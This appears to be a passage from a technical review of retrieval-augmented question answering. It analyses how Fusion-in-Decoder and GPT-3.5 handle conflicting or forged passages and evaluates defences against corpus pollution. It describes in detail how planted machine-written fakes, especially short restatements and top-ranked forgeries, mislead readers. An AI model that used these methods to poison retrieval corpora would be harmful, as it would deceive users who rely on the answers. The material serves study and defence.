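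The experiment supports the mechanism, but only in a simplified setting. The model had eight layers, the facts were invented, and each error was random, so the correct version was far more common in the training text. The model would also memorize a falsehood repeated throughout the corpus. Kim and colleagues leave conflicts between several passages to future work, and those are harder for a reader that has no stored answer.

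But if a reader has already memorized that Hale designed the viaduct, it can reach the same low loss by recalling the answer or by copying it from the passage. Goyal and colleagues found that such examples can gradually make a model rely less on the supplied text. They tracked three language models through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on requests and model answers. On passages about fictional world events, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed the text about 40% of the time before tuning. This rose to almost 90% early in tuning, then fell steadily.

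They attribute this to how the loss changes during training. Examples that the model cannot answer from memory have the highest loss at first, so they dominate the weight updates, and the model learns to answer from the passage. Once it handles those examples well, most of the remaining loss comes from examples where the passage and memory agree, and the model can reduce that loss further by strengthening recall.

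Kim and colleagues seem to report the opposite. After instruction tuning, the language model Pythia answered from memory rather than from an altered text in 18% of cases, down from 87%. But they compared only the start and end of tuning, so they could not have seen a peak in between. In one overall measure from Goyal and colleagues, Llama 2's reliance on the text rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, still slightly above where it began. The makeup of the training data also matters. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supplied text relied more on that text and less on memory.

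On clean data, the loss does not distinguish between copying, recalling and checking when all three give the right answer, so copying is not inevitable. FiD's usual training favours it because the answer is nearly always somewhere in the hundred passages and the reader has not already learned most of the answers.

### When copying counts as success

Studies differ in how they score a reader that follows an altered passage. Longpre and colleagues count following the passage as a success and giving the original answer as a failure. Pan and colleagues do the reverse, as does most later work on misinformation. FiD's results with a hundred altered passages, 64.5% substituted answers and 2.4% original ones, are therefore very good by the first standard and very poor by the second.

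The argument for rewarding answers that follow the passage is that facts change. If Lunn has since designed a replacement for the viaduct, a reader that still answers "Hale" defeats the purpose of retrieval. Users can also see where an answer came from if it was taken from the text. Longpre and colleagues used substitution to imitate an updated fact, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that "Taiwan" is false.

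The argument for rewarding the true answer is that anyone may have written the passage. A user who asks who designed the viaduct wants the designer's name, and a system that repeats any forgery its retriever finds is easy to manipulate. On this view, an update must give the reader some reason to abandon the answer it learned in training. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) takes this position. It reports that instruction-tuned models reject a terse, unsupported falsehood more often than the untuned versions do, and calls that the calibrated response.

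In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues relaxed their rule and replaced answers with something of the wrong type, such as "United Nations" for "Saint Peter" in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven. When they put a name where a date or number belonged, the reader still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training, but this resistance largely disappeared on unfamiliar questions. They treat the resistance as possible robustness to misinformation, since there is good reason to doubt such a passage.

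The right rule also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that making models rely more on the supplied text helped on tasks that concern only that text, but hurt performance on tasks where stored knowledge should take priority. A summary of the Lunn passage has to say "Lunn", even if the reader has stored the correct answer, but an answer to a question about the real viaduct does not.

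Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, avoid taking sides by measuring how far a passage moves the model. They object that the memorization ratio gives one overall number, drawn only from cases in which the text contradicts memory. Their *persuasion score* for a text c and a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

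where the sum runs over all possible answers a. Suppose a reader gives Hale a probability of 0.9 and Lunn 0.1 without any passage, and 0.6 and 0.4 after reading the Lunn passage. It still answers "Thomas Hale", so the memorization ratio records only that memory prevailed. The persuasion score is 0.31, where 0 would mean that the passage had no effect. Averaged over many texts, the score shows how easily answers about a given person or place can be changed, and in the model that Du and colleagues examined most closely, familiar ones were harder to change.

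A true correction and a skilful forgery can have the same persuasion score, so experimenters must still decide which effect they want. Entity substitution cannot settle that, because the sentence "Peter Lunn designed the Orrin Viaduct" is the same whether it comes from a forger or from a historian who has found the original drawings.

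## Fusion-in-Decoder given a hundred passages that disagree

When experimenters put the same false name in every answer-bearing passage, the passages still agree, so FiD has only one candidate answer to copy. A real search is more likely to return a mix of true and false accounts. Chen and colleagues simulated this by applying entity substitution to only some of the passages.

FiD received a hundred passages for each question. On average, 16.7 of them contained the answer on Natural Questions and 21.5 on TriviaQA. The experimenters altered 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the passages that contained the answer. When they altered half on Natural Questions, about eight passages supported each of two answers and more than eighty supported neither. They again kept only questions that FiD had answered correctly and that suited entity substitution, which excluded 70–80% of Natural Questions and about 60%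 of TriviaQA.

### Half the passages on each side

When a random half of the passages were altered, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time on Natural Questions and the substitute 25% of the time. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. About a quarter of the outputs matched neither. Chen and colleagues infer that when the passages offer more than one answer, FiD uses its parametric knowledge to break ties.

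That inference assumes that a reader without memory would choose the two answers equally often. But altered passages are harder to answer from, even when nothing contradicts them. With every passage altered, about a third of FiD's outputs on Natural Questions were neither the original answer nor the substitute. Some substitutes made little sense, such as "Heartbreak Hotel", the random replacement in a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. The choice of questions adds to the imbalance, because the experimenters dropped every question that FiD answered incorrectly with the original passages but could not filter the substitutes this way.

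A fairer comparison is with an imaginary reader that has no preference between the two names. It picks one answer-bearing passage at random and responds as FiD does when all the passages agree. If a share r of the passages is altered, then

P(original) = (1 − r) + r·o

P(substitute) = r·s

where o and s are the shares of original and substituted answers that FiD gives when every passage is altered. The table compares this reader with FiD on a subset of Natural Questions for which Chen and colleagues give figures at all four levels. There, o is 2.4% and s is 65.3%.

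| Passages altered | Original answer, FiD | Original answer, imaginary reader | Substitute, FiD | Substitute, imaginary reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 51.8 | 51.2 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| 75% | 27.9 | 26.8 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

FiD gave the original answer almost exactly as often as the imaginary reader would, so the 52% can be explained without assuming that FiD used memory to break ties. It gave the substitute 6 to 10 points less often than expected, but in most of those cases it gave a third answer. If it had fallen back on memory, it should have given the original answer more often instead.

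Fusion-in-Decoder also does not appear to choose the answer that the most passages support. With a quarter of the passages altered, about three times as many passages supported the original answer as the substitute, so a model that followed the majority would have given the original answer nearly every time.

The evidence that memory influenced FiD's answers is stronger on TriviaQA. The same calculation predicts 52.5% original answers and 26.3% substitutes there, whereas FiD gave 59% and 15%. On Natural Questions, with half the passages altered, the memorization ratio was 70.9% for answers that occurred in the training set and 61.8% for those that did not. The imaginary reader would have a ratio of 59.5% on the answers missing from the training set, so FiD's apparent preference for the original answer nearly disappears for that group. Memory seems to have affected FiD's choice mainly when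 the original answer was in its training set.

This calculation is rough and may understate the role of memory, which could be one reason FiD so rarely gave the substitute even when every passage supported it.

### More plausible alternatives

If FiD rejects substitute answers partly because they are implausible, it should accept more plausible ones more often. Chen and colleagues took substitutes from two datasets built on Natural Questions. AmbigQA lists answers to different readings of an ambiguous question, and SituatedQA lists answers that were correct at different times.

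The paper's main text says that FiD favoured the original answer less when the alternative was realistic, but its appendix describes the opposite as a surprising trend. The figures partly support both. With half the passages altered, using AmbigQA answers instead of random names barely changed the share of original answers (51.8% to 51.1%) but raised the share of substitutes from 24.7% to 27.7%. With SituatedQA answers, the share of originals again barely changed (55.8% to 56.4%), while the share of substitutes rose from 16.3% to 25.5%. Realistic alternatives therefore weakened the preference for the original mostly because FiD gave them in place of third answers.

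The opposite trend is clearest when every passage is altered. FiD still gave the original answer in 14.5% of cases with SituatedQA alternatives, compared with 4.7% with random names. Chen, Zhang and Choi attribute this to familiar answers, which 94.5% of the SituatedQA questions have, compared with 85.9% of Natural Questions as a whole. That explanation does not fit AmbigQA, where the share is 78.4% and original answers also became more common.

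For unfamiliar answers, the ratio with half the passages altered fell from 61.8% with random names to 55.1% with AmbigQA alternatives and 50.0% with SituatedQA ones. This decline is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 5% of the 55 SituatedQA questions, or three questions, have unfamiliar answers. The comparisons also mix different sets of questions. The percentages for random names correspond to 251 and 43 questions, and those for the realistic alternatives to 448 and 55.

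### Which passages count

The evidence that FiD relies on a few passages is much stronger. Chen and colleagues altered passages at random, and also altered those that the retriever or FiD's own attention ranked highest.

The attention ranking comes from Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*. When the decoder writes the first token of the answer, it computes a raw score for each input token j,

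α_j = Q · K_j

where Q is a vector computed from the decoder's current state and K_j is one computed from that token. A passage's score is the average of α_j over all its tokens and over all the decoder's layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Izacard and Grave checked this measure by cutting a hundred passages down to ten. Exact match fell from 48.2 to 42.9 with the retriever's top ten, but only to 46.8 with the ten that had received the most attention. The other ninety passages together were worth 1.4 points.

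Altering the top quarter of the answer-bearing passages, about four on Natural Questions, changed roughly 30% of FiD's answers under either ranking. Altering a random quarter changed 8%. (These figures seem to count only changes to the substituted name.)

The two rankings may not be independent. Izacard and Grave later trained a retriever to reproduce the reader's attention scores, and the FiD model in these experiments comes from that work. If that retriever also supplied the passages, many of the same ones would rank high in both.

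In a more telling reverse test, Chen and colleagues substituted a different answer in all the answer-bearing passages except those ranked in the top few by attention. When only the top passage was left unchanged on Natural Questions, FiD gave the original answer 41% of the time and the substitute 33%, although about fifteen passages supported the substitute. With the top three unchanged, the figures were 69% and 12%, and with the top five, 79% and 6%. The results on TriviaQA were similar.

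Sparing the top five leaves at most five passages with the original answer. Altering a random three-quarters leaves about four, yet FiD then gave the original answer only 28% of the time and the substitute 43%. The number of supporting passages and the knowledge stored in FiD's weights are nearly the same in both tests, so the difference must come from which passages are left. For a forger, one false account of the Orrin Viaduct near the top of FiD's ranking can therefore influence the answer more than several further down, and it can succeed even when the true accounts are not in the minority.

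FiD's ordinary training encourages this selectivity, because the model learns to concentrate more on a few passages when useful ones are scarcer in training. In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained the 220-million-parameter version on ten passages per question, of which one, two or three supported the answer. They then tested it on sixty passages, three of them relevant, so perfectly even attention would give the relevant ones 5% of the total. In the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, the model trained with three relevant passages gave them 11.3%, and the model trained with only one gave them 21.8%.

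That selectivity also has a cost. When three of the ten test passages were relevant, the model trained on one reached an exact match of 88.6, compared with 93.0 for the model trained on three. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that an overly selective reader overlooks useful passages. They could partly correct this without retraining by adjusting the share of attention a_i that each passage receives:

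w_i = a_i^(1/T) / Σ_j a_j^(1/T)

Setting T above 1 spreads the attention more evenly. This might also make FiD weigh more of the passages in a conflict, but the passages tested were only relevant or irrelevant, never contradictory. Spreading attention would also help a forger who had planted many copies low in the ranking.

### Cancelling an answer without replacing it

Entity substitution always gives the model a new name to copy. Chen and colleagues also made edits that remove support for the original answer without supplying another. One original passage for the question of when the Buffalo Bills last won their division contains the words "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East". The table shows the percentage of questions on which FiD still gave the original answer after the experimenters edited every sentence containing it.

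| Edit | Result in the example | One passage | A hundred passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "did not win" | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| Possibility | "might win" | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Future tense | "will win" | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| Verb rewritten by a language model | "lost" | 87.0 | 84.7 |

They conclude that FiD largely ignores such edits and returns a name of the right type, much as extractive readers do. Negation is the most informative of the four edits. Someone who had to name a year would still do best to guess 1995 after reading that the Bills might win in 1995, and FiD was not trained to decline to answer.

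Even the negation result overstates the problem, because software negated the main verb of each sentence whether or not the answer depended on it. The unaltered Lunn passage reads, "The railway company hired Thomas Hale, who designed the Orrin Viaduct in two months." Negating the main verb gives "did not hire Thomas Hale, who designed the Orrin Viaduct", which still names the designer, so a reader that answers "Thomas Hale" has made no mistake.

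The rule also failed on sentences whose main word was not a verb. With a hundred passages, the experimenters could edit every answer sentence for only 15% of the questions that FiD had answered correctly (12% for negation in one variant). On the larger set, where some answer sentences remained unedited, FiD kept its original answer 86.8% of the time after negation. When every answer sentence was negated, it changed its answer in 29% of cases, so the edits had some effect. But if most of the edits did cancel the answer, FiD was often copying an answer from a sentence that denied it.

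### Confidence that does not track the conflict

A reader that cannot resolve a conflict could at least become less confident. Chen and colleagues measured FiD's confidence before and after substitution, using its generation probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities.

On Natural Questions, confidence fell in 48.2% of cases with a quarter of the passages altered, 49.7% with half, 49.9% with three-quarters and 52.2% with all of them. Random variation would also lower confidence in about half the cases. On TriviaQA, confidence fell in 62.3% of cases with a quarter of the passages altered, rising to 74.2% with all of them altered.

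On TriviaQA, FiD's confidence was somewhat sensitive to the altered passages, but probably not because passages disagreed. Disagreement is greatest when about half the answer-bearing passages are altered, and it disappears when all of them are, because they then support the same false name. If FiD were responding to disagreement, its confidence should have dropped most often when about half were altered. It dropped most often when all were altered, which better fits a response to unfamiliar or implausible names.

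The paper defines this measure as confidence in the correct answer, but the figures make sense only as confidence in whatever answer FiD gave. When every passage was altered, FiD gave the correct answer only about 2% of the time on Natural Questions, so the probability of that answer must have fallen in nearly every case, not just 52%. The figures also count a drop from 0.95 to 0.94 the same as one from 0.95 to 0.30, so confidence could still have fallen sharply on some questions.

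The results for negation and the other cancelling edits have a similar problem. The main text reports that confidence, measured by a separately trained score, fell in 30–40% of cases, but the appendix reports 63–70%. Each range is almost exactly 100% minus the other, so the main text probably gives the share of cases in which confidence did not fall.

### Training a second model to abstain

Because FiD's own probability was a poor signal, Chen and colleagues tried a *calibrator*, a small separate model that decides whether FiD should answer or abstain. It combined many decision trees and took two inputs, the generation probability and the encoder's vectors averaged over the length of the text. They trained the ordinary version on examples of right and wrong FiD answers. For the new versions, they added sets of passages that contained a conflict and labeled abstaining as the correct decision.

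Chen and colleagues built the conflicts in three ways. First, they substituted entities in a random half of the passages that contained the answer. Second, they took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and combined the search results for two readings. An example from their talk is the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its general release on 16 November. Third, they took questions from SituatedQA and searched Wikipedia as it stood in 2018 and in 2021. In the table, each row is a way of making the decision, each column is a test set, and the values are the percentage of decisions that were correct.

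| Decision based on | Ordinary questions | Substituted names | Ambiguous questions | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD's own probability | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Calibrator without conflicts | 62.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Calibrator trained on substituted names | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Calibrator trained on ambiguous questions | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Calibrator trained on changes over time | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
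| Calibrator trained on all three | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

The very low scores are puzzling. According to Chen and colleagues, half the examples in each conflict set have no conflict and FiD answers them correctly. Always answering or always abstaining would therefore score 50%. To score 4.5%, a calibrator would have to abstain on nearly all the conflict-free examples and answer nearly all the conflicting ones.

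A likelier explanation is that the scores cover only the conflicting half. All but one of the scores for ambiguous questions correspond to a whole number of the 448 examples in that half. If so, each score is the share of conflicts on which the calibrator abstained, and a calibrator that always abstained would score 100%. The high scores would not show that a calibrator can tell conflicting passages from consistent ones. Only the scores for ordinary questions would fall if a calibrator abstained needlessly, and on those the calibrators trained on ambiguous questions and changes over time did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

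The calibrators transferred poorly to other kinds of conflict. The one trained on substituted names scored 98.6% on new examples of the same kind but 13.6% on ambiguous questions, no better than using FiD's own probability. The one trained on ambiguous questions transferred better, especially to changes over time, although it used only about 5,000 conflicts compared with 36,000 substitutions. The test set for changes over time reportedly had only 55 pairs.

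The calibrator's inputs may explain why training on random substitutions transfers less well to the two realistic sets. FiD encodes passages separately, so the averaged vectors contain no direct comparison between them. A calibrator trained on random substitutions can succeed by recognising names that do not fit their surroundings, but every passage in the realistic sets is genuine text. Those sets mix the results of two searches, which may leave a shared pattern and would explain the better transfer between them. Chen, Zhang and Choi did not test this explanation. Combining all the training data did not solve the problem, as accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 87.9% to 54.5%. Substitutions made up about 85% of the combined set.

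Abstaining is also a poor response to many of these conflicts. Someone who asks about the Harry Potter film would be helped more by seeing both dates. Chen and colleagues call abstention a partial solution and treat detecting a conflict as a first step towards answers that present several candidates. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) argues more strongly that refusing at every disagreement is no improvement, because a properly qualified answer is often possible. It reports that fine-tuning language models on written reasoning about conflicting documents raised their F1 for correct refusals from at most 0.429 to at least 0.826.

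Later work also uses disagreement between passages directly in deciding whether to answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six openly available models on biomedical questions. In the hardest conditions, a score that accounted for the conflict was better than the models' raw confidence at identifying safer answers. Reversing the order of a correct and a contradictory document also changed the models' answers and confidence. FiD avoids this weakness because it encodes each passage separately, without regard to order.

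*NOVA* (2026) trains models to fall back on their parametric knowledge when passages contradict each other, which Chen, Zhang and Choi thought FiD did without being trained to. The model also bases its stated confidence on that knowledge. This loses some correct answers, since one of the passages may be right and the stored answer out of date, but it makes the model's confidence less often misplaced.

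## Fusion-in-Decoder and GPT-3.5 on a corpus polluted with generated text

Chen and colleagues altered passages after retrieval, so the false names always reached FiD, but many of them were implausible. A forger on the open web can use a language model to write fluent text supporting any false answer, but that text can affect a system's answer only if the retriever finds it. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* reports a test of both retrieval and question answering, with FiD and GPT-3.5 as readers.

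The experiments used two sets of questions. NQ-1500 is a random sample of 1,500 test questions from Natural Questions, with 21 million Wikipedia passages to search. CovidNews has 1,534 questions about pandemic news from 2020, with 3.3 million news passages to search. The retriever was either BM25 or DPR, and the reader was either FiD with 100 passages or GPT-3.5 with ten.

GPT-3.5 also wrote the fakes. It invented a short, plausible wrong answer to each question, which three of the four kinds of document then supported:

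- *Background text*: GPT-3.5 answers the question in an article of its own, so any falsehood in it is an unplanned error.
- *Supporting article*: GPT-3.5 writes a new article that backs the wrong answer.
- *Revised passage*: GPT-3.5 changes as little as possible in a real passage to make it support the wrong answer.
- *Restatement*: GPT-3.5 states the wrong answer in ten different wordings.

The experimenters added one kind of document at a time, with one document per question, and split the documents into 100-word passages. The fake documents never made up more than about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus or 0.14% of the news corpus. The restatements came to about two passages per question.

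### How far the scores fell

The table gives exact match on NQ-1500.

| Retriever and reader | Clean corpus | Background text | Supporting article | Revised passage | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, FiD | 49.7 | 47.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 30.5 |
| BM25, FiD | 41.2 | 39.3 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 14.6 |
| DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 3.5 |

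Restatements did the most damage to all four systems, on CovidNews as well. They lowered the score of the best system, DPR with FiD, by 19 points and left BM25 with GPT-3.5 almost unable to answer. Because exact match treats all wrong answers alike, these scores do not show how often a reader gave the planted answer.

Background text barely affected scores on NQ-1500, presumably because GPT-3.5 got many of those answers right. On CovidNews, background text lowered the score of BM25 with GPT-3.5 from 32.6 to 19.8. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 is more accurate on Wikipedia's subjects than on the news because of its training data.

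Pan et al. (2023) also argue that questions with little good evidence are easier to attack. DPR's top 100 passages contained the right answer for 82.7% of NQ-1500 questions but only 57.8% of CovidNews questions, and the first passage with the answer ranked, on average, about 8th on NQ-1500 and 18th on CovidNews. The supporting articles did much more damage on CovidNews, which fits this argument, but the revised passages lowered the two GPT-3.5 systems' scores by a smaller percentage there than on NQ-1500.

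### Retrieval failure and reading failure

A fake does harm only if the retriever returns it and the reader then believes it. The study reports how many questions had at least one fake among the top ten or top hundred passages, which makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately. If q is the share of questions that a fake reaches, and d is the share of previously correct answers that the reader loses when one does, then roughly

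relative loss = q × d

The table applies this to the revised passages and restatements on NQ-1500, in per cent. The last column is an estimate of d.

| Retriever and reader | Kind of fake | Questions reached | Relative loss | Loss where a fake arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, FiD | Revised passage | 92 | 14 | 15 |
| DPR, FiD | Restatement | 77 | 39 | 50 |
| BM25, FiD | Revised passage | 94 | 21 | 23 |
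| BM25, FiD | Restatement | 99 | 65 | 65 |
| DPR, GPT-3.5 | Revised passage | 67 | 26 | 39 |
| DPR, GPT-3.5 | Restatement | 49 | 36 | 74 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | Revised passage | 73 | 32 | 44 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | Restatement | 97 | 87 | 90 |

DPR retrieved restatements less often than revised passages, but the restatements hurt both readers' performance more, so the extra damage arises in reading rather than retrieval. The published explanation is that restatements flood the reader with apparent evidence, but two passages in a hundred are too few to do that. A more likely cause is that FiD relies on a few passages that look highly relevant, and a restatement contains only the false answer, in words close to the question's.

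The choice of retriever explains about half of GPT-3.5's drop to a score of 3.5. BM25 ranks passages higher when they repeat words from the question, and it put a restatement in the top ten for 97% of questions, about twice as many as DPR. If BM25 had done so only as often as DPR, GPT-3.5 would have lost about 44% of its correct answers instead of 87%.

The estimates rest on the assumption that fake passages are retrieved equally often for easy and hard questions. GPT-3.5's higher losses also don't establish that it is more easily misled than FiD. A fake given to GPT-3.5 was one of ten passages and always ranked near the top, whereas a fake given to FiD could rank ninetieth out of a hundred. GPT-3.5 was also reading text it had generated itself, which may have made it more likely to rely on the fakes.

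### An explanation without a test

The experimenters expected these losses because systems "trained on pristine data" look for relevant text and cannot tell whether it is true. This explanation agrees with the argument from FiD's training loss, but the study did not test it. Testing it would require comparing the ordinary FiD with one trained on a polluted corpus.

Clean training may explain why FiD never learned to check its passages, but it does not easily explain GPT-3.5's results. GPT-3.5 had not been trained to answer from reliable retrieved passages, and its general training text included plenty of errors. It still lost at least about as large a share of its score as FiD did, so a reader with more varied training can evidently fail in the same way.

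People did little better at spotting generated text. Three students rated 50 supporting articles and 50 Wikipedia passages and told machine writing from human writing with 57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. All three improved in the second half, so the figure may be too high for people with no practice. The paper describes restatements as easier for people to recognise, but the students did not see any.

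### A detector, a warning and more passages

The study tested several defences, most of them on NQ-1500 with DPR as the retriever. One was a RoBERTa-based classifier that separates generated passages from human-written ones. Its score is the probability that it rates a random generated passage as more likely to be generated than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 50%. After training on 12,000 passages from the same experiment, it scored over 99% on supporting articles and restatements and 91.4% on revised passages, which still consist largely of human writing.

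The researchers then trained a second classifier on existing Wikipedia-style texts by GPT-3, an earlier model. They had chosen these texts to match the fakes in genre, topic and length, but the scores fell to 64.8% on supporting articles, 52.6% on restatements and 50.7% on revised passages. The first classifier, which was nearly perfect, had apparently learned patterns specific to one model and one set of instructions, and a defender seldom knows which model produced the fakes.

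Even a perfect classifier of machine-generated text would flag an accurate summary by a language model and miss a lie written by a person. Hong and colleagues instead trained their discriminator to recognise altered passages.

Another defence was to warn GPT-3.5 in the prompt that some passages might mislead it. The table compares this with voting, in which GPT-3.5 answers from several groups of passages. It also includes FiD's scores without any defence.

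| Kind of fake | GPT-3.5, no defence | GPT-3.5, warning | GPT-3.5, voting | FiD, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting article | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| Revised passage | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 42.8 |
| Restatement | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

The paper labels the undefended baseline in this comparison as FiD with fifty passages. This must be a mistake, because all three figures match the paper's main results for GPT-3.5 with ten passages to the second decimal place, and FiD scored far higher on the same fakes with a hundred passages.

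The warning raised one score, lowered another and left the third unchanged, but the two changes may not be real effects. The baseline scores come from all 1,500 questions, while the scores with the warning seem to come from trials of five wordings on only 300. The average over those trials, 27.2, is also the average of the three scores in the warning column. With 300 questions, a score near 30 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is as large as either change.

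Retrieving more passages, which was meant to dilute the fakes with genuine text, did not help either. The relative loss, averaged over both retrievers and both question sets, stayed about the same or grew. One reason is that FiD relies on a few passages. Another is that a longer list includes more fakes. On NQ-1500, DPR returned a restatement in the top ten for 49% of questions and in the top hundred for 77%.

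### Voting across groups of passages

The most successful defence was to divide fifty passages into five groups by relevance, have GPT-3.5 answer from each group separately, and take the most common answer. A fake passage can then affect only one of the five answers.

Suppose that each group is polluted with probability p, independently of the others, and that polluted groups always give the same false answer while clean ones give the right one. The false answer wins if at least three groups are polluted:

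P(false answer wins) = Σ_{i=3}^{5} C(5, i) p^i (1 − p)^(5−i)

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i groups out of five. For p = 0.3 the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the false answer wins 16% of the time, about half as often as with a single group. For p = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and it wins 68% of the time, more often than with a single group. Voting helps when most groups are clean and does harm when most are polluted.

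Voting should handle the study's attack well because, with about two restatement passages per question, the false answer could usually reach no more than two of the five groups. Five planted copies would be much more dangerous. If all five were retrieved and fell into groups at random, they would pollute at least three groups about 90% of the time.

Even so, voting raised exact match on restatements only to 29.0, well below GPT-3.5's clean score of 37.1. One likely reason is that, in practice, not all clean groups give the right answer, since lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain it. The system also counts only identical answers together, so two votes for the wrong answer, "Peter Lunn", beat three votes for the right one if they are split among "Thomas Hale", "Hale" and "T. Hale".

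The gain of 3 to 5 points may not come from voting alone, since the voting system read fifty passages and the baseline ten. No score is given for voting on a clean corpus, so it is unclear whether voting resists fakes or improves accuracy in general. The sample was probably small, because all three voting scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 300. That would happen by chance about once in 125 times if the experimenters had used all 1,500 questions. FiD with no defence still scored higher than the voting system on every kind of fake, with a fifth as many reader calls.

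A later form of the method comes with a guarantee. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had a language model answer from each of ten passages alone, or state that it did not know. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is a common name for retrieve-and-read systems.) Their system, RobustRAG, extracts the keywords from the answers and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages. For short answers, the threshold is

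μ = min(0.2 n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that yielded an answer. If all ten did, a keyword must occur in two answers, and a single forged passage cannot carry "Lunn" through on its own.

Because one passage can change the keyword list in only a limited number of ways, Xiang and colleagues could check every possible list. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the version built on Mistral-7B answered 61% correctly without an attack. For 26% of the questions, they could prove that its answer would stay correct whatever one forged passage contained. Part of the gap between these figures probably comes from questions with few useful passages. If only five passages yield an answer, the threshold drops to one, so a single forged passage can meet it. Xiang and colleagues say the problem is solvable only while useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

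Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested RobustRAG well beyond that limit, on questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o-mini answered less accurately with RobustRAG than with no defence on three of four question sets when half the passages were false, and on all four when every passage was false. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, benefited from RobustRAG in every case, but it would have been more accurate answering from memory without the passages.

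### Searching again in other words

Dividing passages into groups does not help if the retriever found only polluted ones. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, therefore changed the search. They reasoned that a forger may control the obvious page on a subject but rarely controls every page that mentions the same fact.

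The study simulated the attack by substituting entities throughout whole Wikipedia articles, altering from one to a hundred articles per question. For each original question, GPT-3 then wrote roughly ten very different questions with the same answer, and the system retrieved a hundred passages for each new question.

One original question was which river the ex-soldier Ed Stafford walked along in 2010, and the top-ranked passage, which had been altered, gave the "Panthers River". Rewording the question as "What river did Ed Stafford cross in 2010?" moved an unaltered page about a programme on the walk to the top, and the reader model answered "Amazon".

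To choose between the old answer and the new ones, Weller and colleagues count how many retrieved passages contain the reader's answer and trust the answer if more than five do. If the answer to the original question passes this test, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the passing answers from the new searches.

The readers were FiD and ATLAS, a later model that also combines passages in the decoder but learns retrieval and reading together. The table gives exact match on questions that each reader had answered correctly before the attack, so every undefended score would be 100 if no articles were altered. The two defences use the newly retrieved passages.

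| Questions | Reader | Articles altered | No defence | Majority vote | Redundancy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | FiD | 1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 63.9 |
| Natural Questions | FiD | 10 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| Natural Questions | ATLAS | 1 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 78.1 |
| Natural Questions | ATLAS | 10 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 37.7 |
| TriviaQA | FiD | 1 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 90.8 |
| TriviaQA | FiD | 10 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 62.8 |
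| TriviaQA | ATLAS | 1 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 95.1 |
| TriviaQA | ATLAS | 10 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 68.5 |

The redundancy rule beat both alternatives in every row, by as much as 15 points. A plain majority vote was often worse than doing nothing. Weller and colleagues present it as the earlier study's method, but their version votes across reworded questions, while the original votes across groups of passages from one search. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about the original.

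Some of the gains came without new passages. On Natural Questions with one altered article, FiD scored slightly higher when the redundancy rule used the original hundred passages (65.3) than when it used new ones (63.9). Rewording the questions seems to have been enough to lead FiD to different passages in the same set. New passages mattered more when a hundred articles were altered. The TriviaQA score was then 33.2 with new passages and 19.2 with the original ones.

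An undefended FiD still scored 13.8 when every originally retrieved passage that held the answer had been falsified. Weller and colleagues examined 20 of these correct answers. In 65% of them, the right answer appeared in no passage, so FiD must have used knowledge stored in its parameters, typically for easy questions such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the rest, the right answer was still in a passage because the substitution had missed another form of the name.

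The rule counts passages whether or not they are true. If six retrieved passages from a forged article name Peter Lunn, the system treats "Peter Lunn" as well supported and never uses the new searches. It can also reject a true answer that few pages mention. Weller and colleagues accept that their method will work less well for obscure subjects but argue that forgers mostly attack famous ones.

### Copies that look like confirmation

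Voting and the redundancy rule both treat agreement between passages as evidence. Five passages that name Thomas Hale are strong evidence if five people each consulted the railway's records, but they amount to only one source if four were copied from the fifth.

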